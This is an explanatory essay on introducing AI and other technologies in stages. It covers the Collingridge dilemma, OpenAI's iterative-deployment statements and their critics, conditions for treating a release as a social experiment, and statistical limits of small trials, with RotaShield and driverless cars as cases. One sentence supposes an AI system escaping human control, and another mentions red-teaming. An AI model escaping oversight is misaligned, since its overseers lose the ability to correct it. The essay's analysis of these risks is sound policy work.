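# Introducing powerful technology to the public in stages while the stakes are low: the strategy and its track record

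## What does it mean to introduce a technology in stages?

Introducing a technology in stages means bringing it into use in planned steps, so that lessons from each step can inform the next. The most familiar example is in medicine, where a company tests a new drug on a small group of consenting volunteers and then on larger groups, and a regulator allows it to be sold only after those trials. Researchers continue to study the drug as the wider population uses it. An early mistake should hurt few people, and researchers should be able to learn from it before the drug reaches many.

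The best-known form of the strategy in artificial intelligence (AI) is what OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls iterative deployment. OpenAI releases successively more capable systems to the public and learns from each. Supporters expect people, firms and governments to get used to weak systems before strong ones arrive. Critics object that the company sets the pace itself, that the public never agreed to take part, and that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones.

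### What can be staged

A developer can limit how capable a system is, who may use it, what they may do with it, and how openly it is released. For example, the developer might release a small model to everyone at once but a large one only to a few dozen testers.

Iterative deployment introduces capability in stages, with each new system able to do more than the last. A developer can also release a single system in stages, which is called staged release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing four sizes over nine months (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

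The group of users can start small too. A system's first users are usually the developer's own staff (internal deployment). The developer may then give limited access to chosen outsiders, such as security teams. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI listed restricting access to "trusted users" as one option for future models too risky for ordinary release.

Developers can widen the permitted uses over time. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, its interface only let customers' software send queries to the model. A developer can later add functions to such an interface, such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on data the customer chooses.

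The remaining choice is how open to make a model. A developer can let people use the model on the developer's own servers, or publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

That leak matters because a developer can reverse most of these steps but can't take back published weights. The operator of a hosted model can revoke an account, cap the number of requests or watch for misuse. Solaiman notes that misuse of a downloadable model is hard to track and that users can more easily remove its safety controls. Even a model that only approved researchers may download can leak, because researchers share files. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is therefore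 a final stage, even if the developer planned it as an earlier one.

Opening a system slowly limits the damage from its developer's mistakes, but it also has drawbacks. The more closed a system is, the fewer outsiders can audit it, find those mistakes or study its effects, and the more power stays with the few companies rich enough to build one.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for staging rests on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology, but that both are seldom true at once. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and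 Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in the petrol. Today the damage is well known, but change is hard because so many other technologies have come to depend on the car, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

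He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and limit their consequences, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called a decision "corrigible" if an error in it would come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. He therefore recommended keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and avoiding decisions that cannot be made in increments.

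Staged introduction applies that advice to the timing of release. The aim is to learn about a technology while it is still easy to control, by putting it to real use among a few people or in a weak form, with room to change course before the next step.

Whether staging works depends on the kind of harm. A city with a few hundred cars in 1908 would have learned something about collisions but nothing about smog. Staging can only help if the harm appears at small scale and is reversible, someone notices it and acts before the next stage, and the lesson still applies at that stage.

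*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates the dilemma as a conflict between knowledge and control. It observes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process entrenches the technology, because each stage of use adds customers, products and habits that make it harder to retreat.

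Recent papers on AI raise the same worry. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors worsens the dilemma, because people may recognise the harm only after it has become serious. It also stresses that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and wanted forms of governance that adapt to new evidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma with the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change, and cites risks of generative AI that became apparent only once the systems were widely used.

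Croy raised a more basic objection. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. That decision requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said people lack in a technology's early days. A developer choosing between a month with a hundred testers and a year with ten thousand has the same problem, because it needs an estimate of what might go wrong before it runs the trial that was supposed to supply one. Croy answered that the dilemma is too stark. With most technologies, people are somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and their predictions become reliable gradually. This is probably also the best defence of staging, since staging requires only that each step improve the forecast for the next one.

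Companies that adopt the strategy tend to leave out the participation of the people affected, which was part of Collingridge's thinking. He drew heavily on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, for whom incremental decision-making combined small changes from the existing state of affairs with the participation of those affected, whose constant adjustments to one another head off the worst errors of central planning. Collingridge went as far as to say that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". A company that releases its products in steps makes the small changes without giving anyone a veto.

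### How OpenAI has worded the strategy

In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, Altman meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He preferred a gradual transition to such systems over a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could also work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". He thought releasing weaker versions first would also reduce the number of situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right".

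Altman's reasoning was close to Collingridge's. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without feedback from real use, and that the remedy was a tight loop of rapid learning and careful iteration. But he added that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

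OpenAI explained the reasoning behind the strategy in its 2025 statement on safety. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI as a "discontinuous" moment, a jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems with more caution than their power seemed to deserve, and OpenAI gave its initial decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. It now saw AGI as one point in a "continuous" series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

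The argument for iterative deployment depends on a forecast of how AI will progress. OpenAI acknowledged this when it called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, since people in the field saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending on the kind of progress they expected. The company also hedged the forecast, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

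Two replies criticised different parts of the statement. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the new wording tilts it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, argues that a decent chance of human extinction is a reason to wait, and that OpenAI instead treats the same uncertainty as permission to go ahead and work things out on the way. The disagreement depends largely on whether a serious failure would leave anyone able to learn from it, as Collingridge's idea of low-stakes mistakes assumes it would.

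By April 2026 OpenAI had made the strategy part of its stated principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out" and wrote that the old worry over GPT-2 was misplaced. He also extended the idea under the heading of resilience, writing that no AI laboratory can secure a good future alone and that society has to contend with each level of capability as it comes. His examples were medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, in case models make it easier to create new ones, and using AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as models get better at hacking. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for such work.

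This goes further than the 2023 claim that gradual release would give society time, because it also requires somebody to build the defences. Altman added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company might at times have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious problems before going further.

Collingridge counted long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology is hard to correct. In the same principles, Altman described a company buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small, and pushing to build data centres all around the world. The models may be released in stages, but the investment behind them looks considerably harder to correct.

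### The complaint that the phrase is empty

An early critic, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, thought the phrase committed OpenAI to nothing. After hearing Altman recommend "gradual iterative deployment" at a company conference in 2023, he called it "utterly empty as a safety measure" in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill. He argued that releasing products with known safety problems, repeatedly and gradually, does nothing by itself to fix those problems. He thought nobody would take a drug company seriously if it made the same announcement about a medicine with known safety issues.

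Altman's essay did describe a mechanism, the loop between use and correction, so "empty" goes too far. The comparison with drugs is still a good one, because drug testing also happens in stages. But in drug testing, volunteers consent, the company must produce evidence, and an authority can refuse the next stage. OpenAI's wording included no such safeguards. Altman had promised in 2023 to change course if the balance of risks shifted, but he did not say what measurement would show the shift, and the judgement stayed with OpenAI. He also thought independent audits before release were important, but did not say what would happen after a bad result.

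OpenAI has since partly answered this question. Its April 2026 principles include erring on the side of caution and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which puts the burden of proof on the case for relaxing them. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and tying the first one to whether humans can still monitor what a model is doing.

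This kind of staging requires the developer to have its safeguards ready before it takes the step, whereas in the 2023 essay the safety lessons were to come out of each release. Altman's tone had changed too. In remarks quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said "that would be very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. The thresholds remain a proposal for shared industry standards, so they do not yet bind anyone either.

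### Three claims inside one strategy

OpenAI's statements run together three claims about what early exposure does, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Staged release is supposed to show developers failures and misuse that laboratory tests miss, and so lead them to build a safer next system. Evidence for this would be changes to models or safeguards that developers made after watching users, and signs that those fixes kept working in later systems.

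The claim about society concerns adaptation, meaning changes in habits, defences and institutions outside the developer that reduce the harm a given capability does. Society has adapted if the same capability does less damage after a period of exposure than it would have done without that exposure. Popularity is not evidence of adaptation, because hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot without becoming any harder to defraud.

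The claim about governance is that legislators and regulators write better rules once they have seen a technology at work, and that they do so before the stakes rise. The 2023 essay included this claim along with the other two. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had adopted iterative deployment to understand safety and misuse, give society time to adapt and spread the benefits, and no longer listed regulation as a reason.

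Any of these three effects can easily occur without the others. Suppose a developer notices that fraudsters are using its model to write phishing emails, and trains the next version to refuse. The developer has learned something, and its product is safer. But the people receiving the emails are no better defended against a fraudster who switches to another company's open-weight model, and no law has changed. If their banks start to confirm large transfers by telephone, that protects them whichever model the fraudster uses, and it may happen without the developer learning anything. The effects can also conflict. A release that teaches its developer a great deal may also push rivals to hurry, which is one of the dangers Altman listed in 2023 as a reason to change course.

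## Why should exposure at low stakes help, and what must be true for it to work?

Supporters of staged introduction expect it to work the same way for developers, society and lawmakers. A few people use the technology, something goes wrong where others can see it, and someone responds in a way that makes the next stage safer. A bank might give an AI assistant to fifty of its own staff, discover that it invents overdraft rules, and fix the fault before any customer sees it. If the fault stays hidden, or nobody fixes it, the trial won't make the next stage safer and may leave the bank more confident than before.

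### Learning by trial and error

This reasoning is older than Collingridge. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) traces it to several thinkers, including Lindblom and Karl Popper. Popper preferred "piecemeal" experiments in a limited part of society to revolutionary change. Lindblom argued that people can seldom plan a large change rationally, because they can process only so much information and much of what they would need to know is uncertain or unknown. Usually the best they can do is take small steps and learn from the errors, which he called muddling through.

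The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that efforts to prevent foreseeable risks often weaken people's ability to cope with dangers that nobody foresaw. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm outright, but thought the better strategy was usually resilience, the capacity to learn from error and recover in better shape. On this reasoning, a developer that keeps a chatbot in the laboratory until it has dealt with every misuse it can foresee has done nothing about the others, and the public has had no practice in coping with any of them.

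In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and they agreed with him that complex decisions require trial and error. But they saw four reasons it works badly for environmental hazards. A trial may expose the whole planet. The damage may be irreversible, as when waste contaminates an aquifer that takes centuries to recover. The harm may take a long time to establish, as it did with the pesticide DDT, which took some 25 years. And there may be too many hazards to watch, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals American companies were using.

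Even so, Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators had done better than they expected, partly because regulators did not rely on trial and error alone. Regulators also tried to limit the worst damage in advance, sometimes assumed the worst when uncertain, and ran tests instead of waiting for accidents. Morone and Woodhouse conceded that luck might explain some of the good record, and that some cancers might not have appeared yet. In practice, they differ from Wildavsky mainly on how much protection to put in place before the first trial.

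### Releasing a technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing one is an experiment on society whether or not anyone calls it that, so he argues it should meet standards like those for experiments on people. He adapted the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) into sixteen conditions.

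Seven of the conditions aim to prevent harm. One is "consciously scaling up", which limits the damage from a mistake and makes the mistake easier to learn from. The other six are to first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, monitor what happens, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, avoid locking society into the technology, and avoid undermining society's resilience. Two more call for a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities. The remaining seven concern autonomy and justice, and include extra protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm.

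Gradual scaling is only one of van de Poel's sixteen conditions. A company could release a product in very small steps and still fail most of the others, for example because nobody outside the company can stop the release. He allows stronger moral reasons to override a condition and does not treat the list as a checklist.

*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2025) applies the conditions to schools. Researchers would first explore a tool's likely impact with the people it affects, then test a prototype on a small scale, and then run field experiments. Dekker and colleagues recommend this sequence for tools that leave the teacher in charge, and would make it compulsory once the teacher hands some of the oversight to the system. If an early study showed that schools were becoming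 dependent on a tool, the ethics committee might have to pass the decision about the next stage to a public body. The procedures are only a proposal, but they show how someone other than the developer could control when a tool moves to the next stage.

### How a society adapts

Van de Poel focuses on how to run the experiment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers what everyone else can do once a capability is spreading.

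A new capability can lead to harm through a chain of five steps. Someone develops it, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Developers and regulators can intervene in the first two steps, such as by training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it. Adaptation addresses the last three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage if harm occurs.

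In one of their examples, a criminal uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails (messages tailored to trick a particular person) to employees of an arms manufacturer.

| Step | What happens | How people can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal automates the writing of the emails. | Avoidance: the manufacturer makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes punishment a credible threat. |
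| Initial harm | An email deceives an employee, and the criminal gets into sensitive files. | Defence: the manufacturer trains its staff, installs software that flags suspicious emails, and gives only a few people access to the files, with a colleague's approval. |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses. | Remedy: the manufacturer plants misleading documents among the real ones, and the government gives staff with unwritten know-how less reason to work for the foreign state. |

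These measures, like a bank's telephone checks on large transfers, work whichever model the criminal uses. But Bernardi and colleagues give them only as illustrations and did not test how well any of them works.

In this framework, staged release slows the spread of a capability and so gives people time to adapt, but it is not itself a form of adaptation. Adaptation is a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it worked. The early stages of release also provide information about how people use the system.

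But people have to use the time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that some adaptation happens spontaneously, but it usually benefits from planning and effort. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people became more careful, and partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

### Five conditions for staging to work

No single author sets out everything staging needs to work, so the following list is a synthesis. It restates Morone and Woodhouse's obstacles as requirements and adds others that follow from the adaptation cycle and the idea of successive stages.

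1. The harm shows at small scale.
2. People can undo it.
3. Someone sees it and can act.
4. They act before the next stage.
5. The lesson holds at the next stage.

Small trials usually reveal faults in individual conversations. If a model gives worse career advice to people with foreign names, a few hundred testers can find that out. Small trials are less likely to reveal harms that depend on many people using a system. Bernardi and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend": once people believe that they cannot tell AI fakes from real recordings, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. A trial that gives a hundred testers a video generator would not reveal this harm, because it would not change what an electorate believes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues more generally that small controlled experiments cannot model the effects of AI assistants on a whole society.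 A small stage may also not stay small, because a system's impact can be much larger than expected simply because it turns out to be popular, as *TASRA* (2023) observes.

Undoing a harm means both withdrawing the system and repairing the damage. If a hosted assistant starts giving bad tax advice, its developer can restore the previous version and customers can correct their returns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests that regulators may need the power to compel such a rollback, much as aviation manufacturers must recall faulty products. For some releases, neither withdrawal nor repair is possible. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and within a week someone had leaked it online. People have also used open-weight models to make fake sexual images of real people, and a victim cannot get back every copy.

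Someone must both know about the harm and have the power to act on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that societies tend to manage a risk better when they understand how it causes harm, even if the technology is new. Phishing through a hosted model is a good example, because the developer can notice an account that requests thousands of suspicious emails and close it.

Exposure at low stakes is poorly suited to a gradual handover of decisions to AI. Each company or ministry that lets a system decide may see only its own savings, and nobody is responsible for the combined effect. Sometimes the person who sees a problem can't fix it. A teacher may notice that pupils have stopped drafting their own essays, but only the developer can change the chatbot, and the developer may see only that pupils use it a lot. There are also many models to watch. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained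 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, according to an estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues.

Developers can act before the next stage more easily than anyone else, because they set their own release dates and can quickly change the filters on a hosted model. Governments can sometimes act early too. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread. But institutions are more often slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

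Formal models of adoption speed can partly answer how long a stage should last, but one developer cannot set the pace for everyone. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A developer that delays its next stage may therefore find that a competitor has already begun it.

The last condition matters more for AI than for most of the hazards that Morone and Woodhouse studied. A pesticide is the same chemical in every trial, but each new AI model can do things the previous one could not. When phishing emails improve, a rule that two employees must approve access to sensitive files still works, but training employees to look for clumsy grammar does not, and it may make them trust a well-written fraud. Human supervision could fail in the same way. Bernardi and colleagues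 expect the work of more capable systems to become harder for people to check without help from other AI systems. Defences outside the model probably carry over to new models better than fixes inside it, since they depend less on how a particular model behaves.

### Sudden jumps, patient attackers and false assurance

If capabilities jump, the lessons from earlier models may be useless. Learning to stop a chatbot from insulting people teaches a company little about controlling a system that can break into a power station. MIRI worries that a failure might leave nobody able to learn from it, and that worry is most serious if capabilities jump. OpenAI replies that progress has turned out to be continuous. Some supporters add that withholding models makes a jump more likely, because unused computing power builds up in the meantime (an overhang).

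Both replies depend on a forecast. A better reply is that some preparations are useful whatever model comes next. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, which would help against a cyberattack from any source. Such measures could limit the damage from a moderate jump in capability, but they would not restore people's control over a system that had escaped.

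Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) found other doubts when they invited 303 experts to judge 27 safety measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*; 76 completed the survey. One measure was deploying powerful models in stages, starting with few users and applications and widening access as monitoring increased confidence in the model's safety. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so they were judging something stricter than a company's voluntary policy.

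In their comments, several experts agreed that staging could catch problems early and give people time to adapt. Some thought it would miss risks that appear only with more users or a wider range of users. Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures as priorities, including outside audits and incident reporting, but not staged deployment.

Some of the experts also pointed out that malicious users could wait for the full release, so a developer will learn little from a trial about determined criminals. But a delay can still help defenders who use it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with the weaker models that everyone has. This is a good argument for giving security teams limited access first, but a weaker one for a fixed release date, because the teams may not have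 finished by then.

Individual experts warned that staging could create false assurance if it missed a major risk. For example, if a chatbot seriously harms one user in ten thousand, a trial with a thousand users has about a 90 per cent chance of ending without a case, yet a release to 100 million people would harm about 10,000 of them. Developers can reduce this problem by looking for harm instead of waiting for complaints, as Morone and Woodhouse recommended. Dekker and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers ask users about problems once a teacher no longer supervises a tool closely. Even then, a trial with no reported harm is weak evidence about rare harms, and even weaker evidence about harms that nobody thought to look for.

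### Consent and the burden of proof

The public never agreed to take part in these experiments. Van de Poel takes this objection seriously but does not think individual consent can answer it. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and the information they would need to decide often does not exist yet. Requiring everyone's consent would also give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. Collingridge also wanted vetoes, but for interest groups rather than individuals.

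In place of individual consent, van de Poel asks that people be informed, that a body with democratic legitimacy approve the experiment, and that those affected be able to influence it and withdraw from it. He adds the conditions on fairness so that a majority cannot push the risks onto a minority. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels that builds on his approach, notes that the word "experiment" suggests that the technology can be stopped or adjusted, or that people can withdraw.

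Iterative deployment only partly meets these conditions. People who dislike ChatGPT can stop using it, but they cannot avoid receiving fraudulent emails that others write with it. No elected body approved ChatGPT's release. A government that had approved the stages could therefore give van de Poel's answer to the problem of consent, but a company acting alone cannot.

Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, objects to the strategy's whole rationale. In an essay published by Persona, he describes a government adviser who wanted to let AI spread, pass laws against specific harms as they appeared, and call this the conservative approach. Littlejohn thinks the adviser was treating society like software, whose bugs can be patched later, and he sees the same philosophy in iterative deployment. He appeals to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution,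 who held that the burden of proof falls on the innovator because things are much easier to break than to put back together. Littlejohn worries about harms that no later fix would undo, such as changes in how people relate to each other once machines offer something like companionship.

Wildavsky's work suggests that avoiding change has risks too. And if innovators must prove that a technology is safe for society before anyone uses it, they can never gather the evidence they need. Small trials can provide some of that evidence. Morone and Woodhouse thought that thousands of gene-splicing experiments without a known health problem had shifted the burden of proof onto critics, although some observers still worried about releasing new organisms into the environment.

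Littlejohn wants institutions to have time to adjust, but he does not ask for a complete stop. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that people may be able to choose the rate of a change even when they cannot choose its direction. Supporters of staging say they want something similar. They and Littlejohn disagree mostly about what to do when the evidence from one stage is inconclusive. A company committed to iterative deployment is likely to go ahead with the next release, but Littlejohn's rule would require it to wait.

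## How large should each stage be, and how long should it last?

A trial that finds no harm is reassuring only if it would probably have revealed the harm. If a harm affects users at random, we can easily calculate how many users the trial needs. But people often have to decide how fast to expand a technology's use while still learning whether it is dangerous. Economists who have modelled this decision reach different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of a danger.

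### The rule of three

Suppose a product harms each user independently with the same small probability p. The chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, a developer needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the developer needs at least about 3/p users.

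If no harm appears among n users, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. With 10,000 users, it would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no cases.

A developer can also use the rule to decide how fast to expand. If a trial with 1,000 users harms no one, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The developer therefore cannot rule out harming about 30 people in a next stage of 10,000 users, or 300,000 in a next stage of 100 million. If each stage is ten times the size of the last, the figure stays at about 30, as long as no one was harmed in the earlier stages.

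np ≈ 3 also means that about three people can be expected to suffer the harm in a trial large enough to reveal it reliably. That may be acceptable if the harm is treatable, but the method is unsuitable for any harm that must not happen even once.

### RotaShield

Researchers can also see a case of harm without recognising what caused it. In August 1998 American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. According to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, researchers had not designed the trials to assess that risk, and the link was not statistically significant. The product leaflet nevertheless listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the national system for reporting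 side effects had a search term for it.

Less than a year later, 15 reports of intussusception led the authorities to suspend vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, by which time there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

*Rotavirus Vaccines*, a later review, puts the risk of intussusception from the vaccine at between one in 4,670 and one in 9,474 vaccinated infants. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed between 14,000 and 28,000 vaccinated infants to be likely to include even one case that the vaccine caused. But *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a normal rate of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year, so doctors who followed 30,000 infants for a year would expect 5 to 17 cases without any vaccine and could easily miss three more.

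A later national study found that the risk increased between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. Among those 30,000 infants, fewer than one case would be expected by chance in any two-week period, so three in the same period would stand out. A trial can therefore be much more sensitive if researchers know when to look. RotaShield's harm was also easy to detect because it came quickly. Adding users would not have revealed a slow harm like DDT's any sooner.

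The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* describes these trials as large enough to reveal a risk like RotaShield's. If half the infants received a placebo, about 30,000 received the vaccine, enough, by the rule of three, to detect a risk of one in 10,000. The trials found no link to intussusception. But studies done after licensing in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. Detecting a risk that small reliably would have taken 50,000 to 300,000 vaccinated infants.

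Larger trials would also have done harm by delaying vaccination. Before vaccines, rotavirus killed at least 350,000 people a year worldwide, and licensing new ones took eight more years of research after RotaShield was withdrawn. At some point it is better to release the product and keep monitoring it than to keep enlarging the trial, provided someone is watching, as the people who set up the search term were.

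### Driverless cars

Driverless cars would need a safety trial so long that no company could complete it before release. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing three by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

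Even that is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars kill people, but less often than human drivers, researchers have to compare two rates. By a rough calculation, showing that the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would take more than 20 billion miles of driving, during which the cars would kill over 200 people. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a company would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what it wanted to show about deaths and injuries, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

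Developers can get evidence sooner from more common events, such as minor collisions. But they then have to assume that a car with fewer minor collisions also has fewer fatal ones. A chatbot developer makes a similar assumption if it counts rude answers because dangerous ones are too rare to count.

### Harms that counting misses

The rule of three depends on each trial being an independent draw at the same odds. Three kinds of harm break that assumption.

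A trial with honest customers could greatly underestimate the rate of deliberate harm after release, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works can repeat it thousands of times or sell it to others. Red-teaming, in which the developer hires experts to attack the system, is a better way to test for this kind of harm. The experts' failure to break the system is good evidence only if they are about as skilled and persistent as the real attackers will be, and no formula can establish that.

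Harms can also be correlated. Suppose a hundred banks use the same model to approve loans, and it misjudges borrowers whenever house prices fall sharply. All the banks will then make the same mistake at once. If prices rise throughout a trial, it tests the model in only one set of market conditions, even with 30,000 customers. The rule of three still applies if years replace users. If the dangerous conditions occur once a decade on average, the trial has to last 30 years to have a 95 per cent chance of including them. The developer can instead simulate a fall in prices, but only if somebody has thought of that risk.

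Finally, a more capable system may cause new kinds of harm. Thirty thousand safe uses of a model that cannot write working malware give no upper bound on the harm from a successor that can. Strictly speaking, the count of safe uses restarts at zero with every new model. Developers can argue that a new model is similar enough to the old one for the evidence to carry over, but that argument rests on judgement rather than statistics. The same problem arises in a milder form each time a company updates the software in its cars.

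### If danger becomes clear with time

Because of these gaps, developers and regulators lack good evidence about the worst harms when they decide how fast to expand. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled this decision for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster at an unpredictable time. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability at that point, and some sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of a school system that cannot get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

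People in this model learn only by waiting. If the initial chance that a disaster will ever come is μ, and a disaster that is coming arrives at an average rate of λ a year, then after t quiet years the chance has fallen to

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and about 8 per cent after twenty.

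A sector should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster happening now, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the lasting damage if it cannot. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore go first. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

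Acemoglu and Lensman then calculated how long adoption should take, assuming that a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output and that half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. The better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, the better technology should spread faster instead.

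The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling a survey's estimate of the risk that AI poses to human survival, and they stress how uncertain all such values are. The more robust finding is that companies will adopt too early if they pay for only part of the damage. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while banning the technology from the most dangerous ones until a set date.

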